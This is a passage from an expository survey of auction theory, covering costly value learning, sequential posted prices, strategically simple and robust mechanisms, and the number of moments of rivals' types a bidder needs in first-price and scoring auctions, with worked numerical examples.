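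The bidders cannot generally do as well for themselves. They would keep the whole surplus only if the bidder with the highest value won every auction at a price of zero. Different bidders would then have to be willing to bid in different auctions, and with independent signals two of them would sometimes bid at once and push up the price. Liu and colleagues prove that bidders can come close to the whole surplus only if, in every auction that could arise, either all have the same value or at most one has a positive value.

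These analyses give a range of outcomes instead of a single prediction, and they offer bidders no advice. They still assume that bidders play an equilibrium and share a common prior over values. They also ignore the cost of information, so the range may include outcomes that depend on research nobody would pay for.

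## Auction rules that require no beliefs about rivals

A common prior, a decision rule and a mediator all resolve strategic confusion by giving the bidder a belief about the rivals. A seller can instead avoid the problem by choosing rules under which the bidder's best plan does not depend on what the rivals do. The second-price rule does this for the bidding stage, but a bidder who can learn needs a dominant strategy for the whole game, including the learning stage.

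### Why the second-price auction falls short

*Approximately Revenue-Maximizing Auctions for Deliberative Agents* (Celis, Karlin and colleagues, 2012) describes a buyer who thinks a used car is equally likely to be worth anything between $5,000 and $10,000 to her. Suppose an inspection costs $100 and reveals the exact value, and the seller holds a second-price auction. The buyer should bid the exact value if she has the car inspected, and her estimate of $7,500 if she does not. Only these two plans are worth comparing, and the better one depends on the highest rival bid.

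| Highest rival bid | Average gain from inspecting, then bidding the value | Average gain from bidding $7,500 without inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| $5,500 | $1,925 | $2,000 |
| $7,000 | $800 | $500 |
| $8,000 | $300 | $0 |
| $9,500 | −$75 | $0 |

If the highest rival bid is $8,000, for example, a buyer who inspects wins two times in five and gains $1,000 on average when they win. The expected gain is $400, or $300 after the $100 inspection cost.

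The inspection is worth the most, $625, when the highest rival bid equals the buyer's estimate of $7,500. It is worth more than $100 only when that bid is between $6,000 and $9,000. If the inspection costs more than zero but less than $625, inspecting is better against some rival bids and not inspecting is better against others, so neither plan is dominant.

Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011) point out in *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values* that bidders who must pay to learn their values also have no dominant strategy in an ascending auction or in an eBay-style auction with secret maximum bids.

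### Why a posted price works

Suppose the seller instead offers the car to the buyer for $8,000, take it or leave it. This price replaces the highest rival bid in the table, but the buyer knows it, so she does not have to think about any other buyer. Buying without an inspection would lose her $500 on average, refusing earns nothing, and inspecting first earns $300. She should therefore inspect the car and buy it if it is worth more than $8,000. At any price below $6,000 she should buy without inspecting, and at any price above $9,000 she should refuse without inspecting.

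A seller with several potential buyers can use sequential posted prices, offering each buyer in turn a take-it-or-leave-it price. A buyer who accepts gets the object at once, and one who refuses gets no second offer. If the seller might return with a lower price, a buyer would have to guess whether someone else would take the object first.

Each buyer must also be able to wait for an offer before learning their value. Suppose an inspection costs $300, and the seller offers the car to A for $8,000 and then, if A refuses, to B for $7,000. A inspects the car and refuses it 60% of the time. Once B has an offer, inspecting earns B $900 on average before the $300 fee, or $600 after it, and buying without an inspection earns $500, so B should inspect. But if B had to decide before A replied, inspecting would earn 0.6 × $900 − $300 = $240 on average and not inspecting would earn 0.6 × $500 = $300.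 B would then want to know A's value before deciding whether to inspect.

Buyers' values must also be private and independent. If both buyers worry about the same hidden fault, A's refusal is bad news for B, and how bad depends on how carefully A checked. This matters only because the buyers are still learning their values. *Sequential Posted Price Mechanisms with Correlated Valuations* (2015) explains that a buyer who already knows their value has a trivial dominant strategy when offered a posted price.

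### Why other rules fail

Thompson and Leyton-Brown proved that sequential posted prices give every bidder a dominant strategy whenever values are independent and private. They also proved that, in some settings, any rule with dominant strategies produces the same sales at the same prices as some sequence of posted prices.

Their proof uses bidders whose values are either high or low. Suppose a seller wants both A and B to learn their values. If both values are high, only one bidder can win, say A, and B would have done better not to pay for the information. B's plan to learn can therefore be dominant only if B waits until A's value has turned out to be low. So the seller must deal with A first, and sell to A whenever A's value is high. The price cannot depend on B, who has learned nothing yet, or on what A reports, because A would then report whatever lowered it. A therefore faces a fixed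 price, and the same argument applies to B and to everyone after B.

Celis and colleagues extended the result to any distribution of values, for auctions of a single object in which bidders learn their value exactly or not at all. Both proofs assume the seller does not randomise. Thompson and Leyton-Brown also assume that losers pay nothing, and they left open whether randomising would help.

In the car example, the seller can make inspecting and then bidding one's value a dominant strategy with little loss of revenue if inspections are cheap. Suppose there are two buyers and an inspection costs $5. In 5 per cent of auctions, the seller ignores one buyer, chosen at random, and draws a random price between $5,000 and $10,000. The other buyer gets the car at that price if their bid is higher. Otherwise, the seller holds an ordinary second-price auction. An inspection is worth $208 on average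 against the random price, which each buyer faces 2.5 per cent of the time, so it is worth at least $5.20 whatever the rival does. The random prices cost the seller about 2.5 per cent of revenue. But if an inspection cost $100, the seller would have to use the random price 96 per cent of the time.

### What posted prices cost the seller

Sequential posted prices use less information than an auction, so the object may go to a buyer who does not value it most. But they require less learning, because the remaining buyers need not investigate their values after a sale.

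In an example from Celis and colleagues, two bidders have values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and learning a value costs 0.01. The best price for the last bidder is 0.5, which earns 0.25 on average. The price p for the first bidder should therefore maximise p(1 − p) + 0.25p, which gives p = 0.625 and average revenue of 0.391.

The table compares the seller's best posted prices with a second-price auction without a reserve price. "Total" is the average value of the object to whoever gets it, minus all learning costs. The last two rows use the 0-or-1 game, with the auction in its pure equilibrium. In that game, the seller's best posted price is just under 0.8 for every bidder.

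| Values and cost of learning | Bidders | Auction: revenue | Auction: total | Posted prices: revenue | Posted prices: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, 0.01 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.647 | 0.391 | 0.523 |
| Evenly spread, 0.01 | 5 | 0.667 | 0.783 | 0.601 | 0.708 |
| 0 or 1, 0.1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 or 1, 0.1 | 10 | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When learning is cheap, the auction creates more value than posted prices. It also earns the seller more with five bidders, and with two bidders if the seller sets a reserve price of 0.5, which raises revenue to 0.417. When learning is expensive, posted prices can leave the seller and bidders better off in total. With ten bidders and a cost of 0.1, about two bidders learn on average under either rule. In the auction they learn at the same time, and a quarter of the time both find that the object is worth nothing to them. Under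 posted prices, bidders learn one at a time until someone finds a value of 1.

A seller who cares about total value would choose different prices. In the 0-or-1 game with two bidders, suppose the seller offers the object to the first bidder at just under 0.8 and then to the second at just under 0.2. The first bidder learns their value, and the second, if offered the object, buys without learning. Total value is 0.65, as in the auction's pure equilibrium, but the bidders do not have to work out which of them should learn. Revenue is 0.50, twice what the auction earns.

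Celis and colleagues also prove a general upper limit on what a seller can earn, using any non-random rule with dominant strategies, from bidders who have to pay to learn their values. In the car example, a buyer facing a posted price behaves the same way whether the car is worth $5,200 or $6,000 to her, because she never inspects at prices below $6,000. Values between $9,000 and $10,000 are likewise interchangeable. Celis and colleagues therefore raise every value below the lower threshold to that threshold, and reduce every value above the upper threshold to the upper one. The limit is the most a seller could earn from bidders who know these adjusted values.

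Earlier work on informed bidders showed that well-chosen posted prices always earn at least a certain share of that maximum, and the same guarantee holds here. The share is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, for a single object or several identical ones. It is one half for matroids, a broader class of limits on who can win together, and one third when winners must satisfy two such limits at once.

These are worst cases. In the example with two bidders and a learning cost of 0.01, posted prices reach 94 per cent of the upper limit of 0.416. The guarantee requires independent private values, publicly known distributions and all-or-nothing learning at a known cost. It is also relative only to other dominant-strategy rules, and Celis and colleagues note that rules requiring only a Bayes–Nash equilibrium can earn more. When the seller has several objects, some other dominant-strategy rules also earn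 more than posted prices.

With posted prices, bidders do not need beliefs about their rivals, but the seller still needs to know the distribution of bidders' values to choose good prices.

### When bidders can study one another

Thompson and Leyton-Brown's result assumes that nobody can investigate a rival's value. *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents* (Larson and Sandholm, 2005) allows it and lists four properties that a seller might want. The paper concludes that no rule has all four for every possible kind of bidder.

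| Property | What a seller might do without it |
|---|---|
| Every bidder can sometimes affect the outcome | Sell at random, or let one person always decide |
| The seller plays no part in how bidders learn their values | Advise bidders when to investigate |
| Nobody studies a rival's value in equilibrium | Pay bidders who are good at valuing the object to do it for others |
| Nobody acts in a way that would convince rivals their true value is impossible | Accept that bidders will mislead one another |

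Suppose it is costly for B to learn B's own value, and pointless if A's value is high. If the rules do not reveal whether A's value is high, B has a reason to study A. If they do, A has a reason to make its value seem high even when it is not, so that B gives up.

Posted prices appear to avoid this dilemma when values are independent. A can appear to have a high value only by accepting and paying the price, so bluffing does not help. B can wait for A's reply, and once B has an offer, whether B should take it does not depend on A. Larson and Sandholm publish only an outline of their proof, and it uses a case in which A gets the object whenever B's value is low. That case does not arise with sequential posted prices, because A gets no second chance after refusing. If values are correlated, though, B might study A's value as an easy way to learn about B's own.

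Larson and Sandholm would keep the requirement that bidders do not mislead one another, because they want to reduce the strategic thinking bidders must do. They find it more promising for the seller to guide learning, for example by asking bidders one at a time to investigate, though the seller would then need to know something about how bidders learn and what it costs them. They also suggest rules that prevent bidders from studying rivals only when bidders' abilities to learn are fairly similar.

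Gleyze and Pernoud have a more general result, which does not assume that the seller stays out of bidders' learning or that bidders are honest. They call a rule informationally simple if nobody gains by learning about other people's preferences. Selling copies of a book to anyone who pays $20 is informationally simple, because one reader's purchase does not affect another's. Gleyze and Pernoud prove that, apart from special cases, a rule is informationally simple only if it meets a separability condition that excludes most rules of economic interest. They add that changing the payments does not remove the incentive to learn about rivals.

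A designer could respond by letting bidders learn during the sale, as sequential posted prices do, or by accepting a weaker standard than dominance. In Ozbek's two-stage design, for instance, honesty is best for a bidder only if the others are honest. Feffer's coarse beliefs equilibrium is another weaker standard, which allows bidders to learn something about their rivals.

### Rules that require only simple beliefs

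In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018), Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li call a rule strategically simple if each person can choose well using only beliefs about the others' preferences and the assumption that the others are rational. No one needs beliefs about what the others believe. Every rule with dominant strategies is strategically simple, and so are some rules without them.

An earlier version, *Simple Mechanisms* (2017), compares two ways of arranging a trade between a seller and a buyer. In one, the seller names a price no higher than a fixed cap, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Suppose the object is worth $5 to the seller, who thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20. The seller should ask for $12.50, or the cap if that is lower. The buyer should accept any price below their own value, whatever they believe about the seller.

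In a double auction, the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The seller wants to ask for as much as the buyer is offering, so the seller's best price depends on the buyer's offer. That offer depends on what the buyer expects the seller to ask, because the buyer wants to offer as little as the seller will accept. A first-price auction has the same problem.

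A second-price auction is strategically simple if bidders know their values, but not if they must first decide whether to learn them. In the 0-or-1 game, bidder A should learn its value only if bidder B is unlikely to learn its own, and whether B learns depends on what B expects A to do. A price cap remains strategically simple even if the buyer has to pay to learn, because the seller must consider the buyer's cost of learning but not what the buyer believes about the seller.

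### Rules that work whatever bidders believe

In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris studied when a designer can achieve a goal whatever the participants believe about one another and about one another's beliefs. For a broad class of goals, they proved that this is possible only if honesty is each person's best choice whatever information the others have, provided the others are also honest. With private values, honesty must therefore be a dominant strategy. This result can fail under extra constraints, such as requiring the participants' payments to add up to zero.

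Bergemann and Morris assume that participants know their own preferences from the start. In the car auction, a buyer who pays for an inspection and then faces a rival bid of $9,500 regrets paying for it. Bidding her value was right whatever the rival knew, but whether the inspection was worth its price depended on the rival's bid.

Such strong requirements limit what a seller can achieve even when bidders are informed. In *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely find a case in which a seller has good reason to accept these limits. If the distribution of values meets a certain condition, a seller who judges each rule by its worst result across all the beliefs bidders might hold can do no better than the best dominant-strategy rule.

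Pham and Yamashita (2023) show in *Auction Design with Heterogeneous Priors* that this can hold even for a seller who knows that the bidders' priors are close to the seller's own. Bidders in both papers know their own values, so neither result shows whether a seller this cautious should replace a second-price auction with posted prices when bidders still have to learn theirs.

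## Coarse beliefs equilibrium

Posted prices let bidders ignore their rivals completely. Under Feffer's weaker standard, bidders may need to know something about their rivals, but a few facts they can find out must be enough to determine their best bid. First-price auctions meet this standard, but some auctions in which firms compete on both price and quality do not.

### The game

Feffer's game has four steps.

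1. The seller announces the rules, and each bidder sees their own type, meaning their value or their costs.
2. Each bidder privately picks a finite number of moments of the type distribution.
3. Each bidder learns those moments exactly.
4. Each bidder updates their beliefs and bids.

Types are independent draws from a distribution with density g. A moment is any average of the form ∫ζ(x)g(x)dx, where the bidder chooses the function ζ. If ζ(x) = x, the moment is the mean. If ζ(x) is 1 for x below 0.5 and 0 above, the moment is the probability that a rival's type is below 0.5.

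A bidder's choice of moments sorts all possible type distributions into cells, and the bidder learns which cell contains the true one. Learning is free in this model, and each bidder may start with any beliefs about the type distribution.

### A bid that is best at every admissible belief

A strategy in this game consists of a learning plan I, which says which moments to learn for each type, and a bidding plan a, which says what to bid after each finding. Let U(I, a) be a bidder's payoff when the rivals follow their own plans. The plans (I\*, a\*) form a coarse beliefs equilibrium if, for every bidder, every type, every alternative (I, a) and every prior π over type distributions,

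E_π[U(I\*, a\*)] ≥ E_π[U(I, a)].

In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, this inequality must hold only for the common prior. In a robust equilibrium, it must hold for every prior, even though bidders have learned nothing. Feffer's concept lies between them, because learning rules out some beliefs and the bid must then be optimal under all that remain.

Gretschko and Mass use a more permissive concept in *Worst-Case Subjective-Belief Equilibria in First-Price Auctions*. Each bidder picks one admissible belief and bids optimally against it. Many equilibria then exist, and they write that the auction essentially becomes a coordination game.

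| Equilibrium | What bidders know about the type distribution | Beliefs at which a bid must be best |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes–Nash | A shared prior | The shared prior |
| Subjective-belief | A few given facts, such as the mean | One admissible belief, which the bidder picks |
| Coarse beliefs | Finitely many moments, which the bidder picks | Every admissible belief |
| Robust | Nothing | Every belief |

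Feffer proves a theorem that makes coarse beliefs equilibria much easier to find. Each type distribution has ordinary equilibrium bids, the ones that would follow if everybody knew that distribution. A coarse beliefs equilibrium exists if and only if these bids are the same for all the distributions consistent with what a bidder has learned.

The proof is short. A bidder might be certain that a particular distribution is the true one and that everyone else thinks so too, so the bid must be an ordinary equilibrium bid for that distribution. Conversely, a bid that is best under each remaining distribution is also best under any mixture of them, so the probabilities the bidder assigns to them do not matter.

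### Two moments for a first-price bidder

The equilibrium bid against one rival, which is the rival's average value when that is below the bidder's own, is a ratio of two moments:

b(v) = ∫₀^v x g(x) dx ÷ ∫₀^v g(x) dx.

The denominator is the probability that the rival's value is below v. The numerator is the average of the rival's value, counting every value above v as zero. The table gives both for a bidder with a value of 0.5, under the three distributions that left the mean-only bidder confused.

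| Density of rivals' values | Probability below 0.5 | Average, counting only values below 0.5 | Bid | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (evenly spread) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 6x(1 − x) (clustered in the middle) | 0.5 | 0.15625 | 0.3125 | 0.094 |
| 12(x − 0.5)² (clustered at the ends) | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.188 |

A bidder who learns the figures 0.5 and 0.125 still knows little about the distribution. Rivals' values above 0.5 might all be just above it or all close to 1, and those below 0.5 might be evenly spread or all close to 0.25. The best bid is 0.25 in every case, so the bidder doesn't need to choose among them.

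The bidder needs to know how often the rival is weaker and how strong those weaker rivals are on average, rather than the mean and median that a market researcher would probably report first. In a procurement auction, where the lowest price wins, a firm with costs of $5 million would find out what share of its competitors have higher costs and the average of those higher costs. If that average is $6.5 million, the firm should bid $6.5 million.

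Neither moment alone is enough to determine the best bid. The table shows that best bids can differ even when the probability is the same. Likewise, when the other moment is 0.125, the best bid is 0.25 if half of all rivals are below 0.5 but 0.3125 if only two fifths are. Feffer proves that no other single moment is enough either.

Bidders need fewer moments in other auctions. In a second-price auction, they need none because bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. In an all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids, the equilibrium bid with two bidders is the numerator of the ratio, so one moment is enough.

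The result depends on rivals playing their equilibrium strategies, because a rival who is wrong about the distribution bids differently, which changes a bidder's best bid. In Feffer's equilibrium, a bidder doesn't need to choose a belief about the type distribution, but must still trust that rivals have done the right research.

### More than one rival

With several rivals, the best bid depends on the highest rival value, so the two moments that determine the bid against one rival are no longer enough. Suppose a bidder with a value of 0.5 faces two rivals, and learns that each has a value below 0.5 half the time and that those lower values average 0.25. If the lower values are evenly spread between 0 and 0.5, the higher of the two averages 0.333, and that is the best bid. If they are all close to 0.25, the best bid is close to 0.25.

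Feffer answers that an auction with several rivals is equivalent to one with a single, stronger rival, and that the bidder should learn the two moments of that rival's distribution. A researcher could learn these moments by collecting data on many firms, repeatedly drawing groups of the right size, and recording the strongest firm in each group. This works but requires data on individual firms. A bidder who can learn only averages over single rivals, such as "half are below 0.5", cannot use them to calculate averages over the strongest of several.

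### Auctions on price and quality

In a scoring auction, each firm offers a price and a quality, and a published formula, the scoring rule, combines them into one score. Sano and Tsuruoka (2026), in *Uncertain Quality Evaluation in Procurement Auctions*, give the example of a town that wants a street repaired at night. One firm might propose laying steel plates to keep pedestrians from falling, and another might propose lighting. In 2021, public buyers in Europe awarded 57 per cent of contracts above €150,000 on a combination of price and quality, according to *Bidding on price and quality* (Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues, 2023).

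In a first-score auction, the winner supplies what it offered at the price it named, while in a second-score auction it only has to supply a contract that matches the second-best score. Sano and Tsuruoka know of no public buyer that uses the second-score format.

Firms in these auctions differ in more than one way. Asker and Cantillon (2008) stress that the cheapest supplier of the basic version need not be the cheapest at improving it. Feffer gives each firm a fixed cost f and a marginal cost m. In the simplest case, supplying quality q costs mq² + f, and m and f together are the firm's type.

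Everybody can tell which of two firms is stronger when there is only one kind of cost, but with two kinds the ranking depends on the scoring rule and sometimes on the competition. Whether a few moments are enough depends on this difference.

### When the ranking of firms is fixed

Suppose the firm with the lowest price per unit of quality wins. Firm A has m = 16 and f = 1, and firm B has m = 8 and f = 2, so the basic job costs A less but improvements cost it more. Both break even at a price of 8 per unit of quality, A by offering quality 0.25 for 2 and B by offering quality 0.5 for 4.

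At any higher price per unit, s, A can earn at most s²/64 − 1 by winning, and B can earn at most s²/32 − 2, which is exactly twice as much. The same s is therefore best for both firms, whatever their rivals are like, so they always tie.

Suppose instead that quality earns a discount, and the firm with the lowest evaluated price, p(1 − q/2), wins, where p is its price and q its quality. Firm C can supply only the standard quality, q = 0, at a cost of 8.75. Firm D has m = 10 and f = 9.3. D's best break-even offer is quality 0.3 at a price of 10.2, which gives an evaluated price of 8.67, slightly below C's 8.75.

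The table shows each firm's best offer against a rival whose evaluated price is equally likely to be anywhere in a certain range.

| Rival's evaluated price | C's best evaluated price | D's best evaluated price | Which firm ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 8 and 10 | 9.375 | 9.34 | D |
| Between 8 and 13 | 10.875 | 10.89 | C |

When competition is weak, D has more reason than C to hold out for a high price. D responds to a higher price by offering more quality, which earns a larger discount. Each extra dollar of evaluated price therefore adds more to D's profit than the one before, rising from $1.18 at the break-even point to $1.30 at 10.89, while it always adds $1 to C's profit. As a result, C loses to D when competition is fierce and beats D when it is weak.

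Feffer's condition rules out such reversals by requiring that if one type beats another under some type distribution, it does so under every type distribution. The 2024 paper calls this equilibrium invariance, and the revised version, *Belief Precision and Simplicity in Scoring Auctions*, calls it the fixed-order property.

### Two moments or no finite number

Feffer's main theorem is that a first-score auction's belief precision, the number of moments it needs, is either two or infinite. It is two exactly when the ranking of types is fixed.

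When the ranking is fixed, two moments are enough. One can replace every possible rival with an equally strong firm that has the bidder's own marginal cost. The replacements differ only in fixed cost, so the auction becomes an ordinary one with a single kind of private information. The bidder averages the fixed costs of the replacements it would beat and offers the contract on which a firm with that average fixed cost would just break even. As in the first-price auction, this average is a ratio of two moments.

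For example, suppose the replacements that firm B would beat have fixed costs evenly spread between 2 and 6, with an average of 4. Under the price-per-quality rule, a firm with m = 8 and f = 4 breaks even by supplying quality 0.71 at a price of 8, so B makes that offer. Carrying it out costs B 6, leaving a profit of 2.

This procedure fails if the ranking depends on the type distribution, because B would then need to know the distribution to find out which rivals it beats. Feffer proves that no finite number of moments solves this problem. If n moments were enough, any small change in the type distribution would affect the firm's bid only through those n moments. But the bid should change when probability moves from rivals that beat the firm to rivals that only just lose, and not when it moves among the rivals that beat the firm.

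The n averages must therefore reflect exactly where the boundary between the two groups lies. If the boundary moves when the distribution changes, Feffer can find n + 2 distributions with n + 2 different boundaries, and shows that tracking them takes at least n + 1 independent averages. This contradicts the assumption that n averages are enough, for any n.

The theorem requires bids to respond smoothly to the moments, and each type distribution to have a single symmetric equilibrium. It also covers only exactly optimal bids. In the example with C and D, the ranking reverses by less than half a per cent of the price, so a firm that guessed wrongly about such a reversal might lose very little. The theorem does not measure how well a firm could do with two or three moments when bidding optimally requires all of them.

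### A test that requires no equilibrium

Feffer turns to the second-score auction because checking every type distribution for reversals would be infeasible. In that auction, a firm's dominant strategy is to offer the highest-scoring contract on which it would break even. Types therefore rank by their break-even scores under any type distribution.

Feffer proves that a first-score auction needs only two moments if and only if it gives every type the same expected outcome as the second-score auction, under every distribution. When competition becomes extremely intense, firms cannot ask for much profit, so their offers approach their break-even contracts. If the firms' ranking never changes, it must therefore always be the break-even ranking. The same firms then win in both formats, and by standard arguments their expected profits and average spending on quality are also the same.

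Firm B illustrates the last point. In a second-score auction, B has to match the score of the rival it beats. Against a replacement with fixed cost z, it supplies quality with q² = z/8 at a price of 2z, and earns z − 2. Since z averages 4, the average price is 8, the average of q² is 0.5 and the average profit is 2. These are the same as in the first-score auction.

The figures agree because effort, q², on the break-even contract is z/8, which is linear in the fixed cost. In the second-score auction, the firm supplies the average of its break-even efforts against different rivals. In the first-score auction, it supplies the break-even effort for the average rival. The two are equal under every distribution only if effort is linear in fixed cost. This is Feffer's test, and it uses only each firm's break-even offer, not an equilibrium.

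| Scoring rule | Who wins | Break-even effort when costs are mq² + f | Moments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasilinear | Lowest p − kq, with k fixed | k²/(4m²) | 2 |
| Price per quality | Lowest p/q | f/m | 2 |
| Quality discount | Lowest p(1 − q/2) | [(4 − √(16 − 12f/m))/6]² | No finite number |

The quasilinear rule passes because a firm's fixed cost has no effect on the quality it should offer. The same is true of any rule that rewards quality by another suitable formula and subtracts the price. Price per quality also passes, but the quality discount fails. With m = 10, a firm breaks even with an effort of 0.04 if its fixed cost is 6.8 and 0.16 if it is 11.2. The average of these efforts is 0.10, but the break-even effort at the average fixed cost of 9 is 0.082.

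A buyer could use the test to choose between formulas that look equally reasonable. Under a quality discount, bidders would need to know the whole distribution of their rivals' costs, whereas a quasilinear rule rewards quality without requiring that knowledge. Feffer suggests that a fixed ranking could also let firms learn from past auctions, even ones with a different number of bidders, and work out their bids without solving the much harder equations that other scoring rules involve.

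### What changed in the revised version

Feffer's Stanford page gives the abstract of the revised version as it stood in late 2026. The revision still includes the dichotomy between two moments and full knowledge, the fixed-ranking condition and the equilibrium-free test. While the 2024 paper starts from coarse beliefs equilibrium and studies which auctions have one, the revised version starts from belief precision as a measure of how simple an auction is, then introduces the game of learning and bidding to justify that measure.

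The abstract refers to "robust equilibria" of the learning game and does not use the term "coarse beliefs equilibrium". These equilibria differ from robust equilibria in the older sense, in which bidders learn nothing, so the earlier name, "coarse beliefs equilibrium", is clearer when comparing the two.

### Few moments, but still hard to play

Belief precision measures only one kind of difficulty. Camboni and colleagues studied another in a laboratory experiment with 360 participants, mostly undergraduates in Milan. Participants acted as sellers in pairs for 15 rounds, with a fifth of them in each of five auction formats.

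In the main scoring auction, a seller's score was 50 + 2q − p and the cost of quality was q²/(4θ), where θ was the seller's efficiency, a whole number from 1 to 10 that only the seller knew. Everyone knew all ten numbers were equally likely. The best quality to offer was 4θ, whatever the rival did. For instance, a seller with θ = 5 should have offered quality 20 at a price of 28. The other formats let sellers choose only a price, only a quality, or both with one of them limited to two options.

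| Format | Average score compared with prediction | Buyer's share of the potential gain | Total share of the potential gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and quality, both free | −14.4% | 62.5% | 82.3% |
| Price and quality, price limited to two options | −9.5% | 62.0% | 80.5% |
| Price and quality, quality limited to two options | −6.0% | 59.7% | 80.1% |
| Quality only | +4.4% | 66.5% | 83.4% |

In theory, the buyer should have done best with the full scoring auction and noticeably worse with the quality-only one. In the laboratory, the buyer did at least as well with the quality-only auction as with the full scoring auction. The price-only auction was the worst for the buyer, as predicted. Offers were 2.7 times as spread out in the full scoring auction as in the quality-only one. Because the less efficient seller sometimes won, 6.3 per cent of the potential gain was lost in the full scoring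 auction, compared with 1.6 per cent in the quality-only one.

Participants improved with practice. Over the last five rounds, scores in the full scoring auction were 7.5 per cent below the prediction, rather than 14.4 per cent. Camboni and colleagues compared their data with bids for Californian highway contracts, where firms offer a price and a completion time. About 30 per cent of the variation in the firms' completion times remained unexplained, close to the 28 per cent for quality in the experiment.

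This is good evidence that bidding on two things at once is difficult, but it is not evidence about missing beliefs. The scoring rule is quasilinear, so it passes Feffer's test, and the experimenters told participants the type distribution. An auction can therefore require very little information about rivals and still confuse people in the ordinary sense.

### Changing weights and uncertain scores

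A firm that understands one scoring auction may next face one with different weights. In Feffer and Tokarski's example, Chilean hospitals buy medicines on a shared platform where each hospital sets its own weights on price and other features, so a supplier may face hundreds of variants. They ask when a bidder who knows how to play one variant can apply that knowledge to another. They study this in a simpler model where each seller's quality is fixed and public and sellers compete on price alone.

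Under a linear rule, with score −λp + (1 − λ)q, knowledge carries over because a seller with quality q effectively has a head start of q(1 − λ)/λ in money. With λ = 0.5, a seller with a cost of 100 and a quality of 20 should bid as if its cost were 80 in a plain lowest-price auction, then add 20 to the price. With λ = 0.8, the head start is 5, so it should bid as if its cost were 95 and add 5. The reasoning is the same in both cases, although the best bid also depends on how the rivals' head starts change.

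Many buyers instead award price points according to the ratio of the lowest price to the seller's own. For example, two sellers might have quality scores of 0.5 and 0.9. If price has a weight of 0.2, the weaker seller can gain at most 0.2 points on price but trails by 0.32 on quality, so it can never win. If price has a weight of 0.6, it trails by only 0.16 on quality and can win. Changing the weight therefore changes who is competing, and understanding the auction at one weight does not carry over to another. Feffer's test does not cover this ratio rule, because a seller's score depends on its rivals' prices.

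Sano and Tsuruoka instead study auctions in which reviewers judge quality with some error. This error makes first-score and second-score auctions differ even under a quasilinear rule. Firms bid more cautiously in a first-score auction because luck partly decides the winner, while in a second-score auction they still do best to offer their break-even score. Under certain conditions, the second-score auction also gives the buyer better quality at a lower price.

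Such errors undermine the two-moment result in general, since a firm may now lose to a weaker rival or beat a stronger one, and so has to consider every possible rival. But they make the bidder's task easier if the difference between the reviewers' errors on two offers is uniformly distributed over a wide enough range. A firm's chance of winning then rises linearly with its lead over the rival, so only the rival's average score matters. In equilibrium the firm needs just one moment, the mean, which was not enough in the first-price auction.

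### When learning has a price

Feffer's bidders learn moments for free. Once learning costs something, the decision to learn depends on the prior again. Suppose the first-price bidder with a value of 0.5 thinks that evenly spread values and values clustered in the middle are equally likely. Finding out which is true would raise this bidder's expected gain by about 0.002, or 2 per cent. A bidder already convinced that values are evenly spread would expect to gain nothing from the same research. If the research costs 0.001, only the first bidder should pay for it, and neither can show that the other's prior is wrong.

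The confusion then moves from the bidding stage to the learning stage. The small stakes make this somewhat less worrying, because a bidder who relies on a reasonable prior instead of doing the research will often lose little.

### When bidders are still learning their own values

In a first-price auction, the useful moments depend on the bidder's own value. A bidder with a value of 0.5, for example, needs to know about rivals with values below 0.5.

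Feffer does not consider a bidder who has to choose the moments before learning their own value. The formula for the bid implies that this bidder would need the probability and the average below every possible value, which together amount to the whole distribution. No finite set of moments would be enough, so a first-price auction would no longer have a coarse beliefs equilibrium.

Bidders who learn only coarsely about their own value have fewer possible estimates of it, so they need to collect fewer facts about rivals. For example, suppose a bidder plans to ask only whether their value is above 0.5, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Their estimate will be either 0.25 or 0.75. Four moments chosen in advance, two for each estimate, are then enough to determine their bid against a rival who bids as in the standard equilibrium.

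The order of research therefore matters, and the better order depends on the model. Pernoud and Gleyze's bidders save money by studying their strongest rival first and then deciding how closely to study their own values. Feffer's results suggest the reverse order for research on the type distribution, since bidders who know their own values can ask much narrower questions about everyone else.

A second difficulty arises if rivals learn their own values only coarsely, because they then bid on their estimates. Suppose values are evenly spread, but the rivals' partial research leaves their estimates clustered in the middle. A bidder with a value of 0.5 who studies the distribution of values will correctly find the moments 0.5 and 0.125 and bid 0.25, but the right bid, given the distribution of estimates, is 0.3125.

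A bidder could study estimates instead, for example by working backwards from past bids, and Feffer's results would apply with estimates in place of types. This works only if rivals still learn as they did before. How much they learn depends on what learning is worth, which depends on the type distribution. In a first-price auction between two bidders, knowing one's own value exactly is worth 0.0417 against an informed rival if values are evenly spread, and 0.0348 if they cluster in the middle. If learning costs 0.035, it is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

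No finite list of moments determines how much learning one's own value is worth. Before learning it, a bidder has to average over all the values that they and the rival might have, and two distributions can agree on any given list of moments and still give different averages. A bidder who wants to predict how much the rivals have learned about themselves may therefore need the whole type distribution, even in an auction where two moments would be enough to choose a bid if all bidders knew their own values. Two exceptions are a second-price auction with private values and secret learning, where a bidder's best bid is their own estimate whatever the rivals have learned, and a first-price auction in which learning costs so little that rivals learn their values under every plausible distribution.

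No published model seems to combine learning about one's own value with learning about the type distribution. Pernoud and Gleyze assume that everyone knows the distribution, and Feffer assumes that bidders know their own types. Gretschko and Mass come closest. They study bidders who know only the mean, partly because rivals research their own values unobserved, but their model does not include that research.
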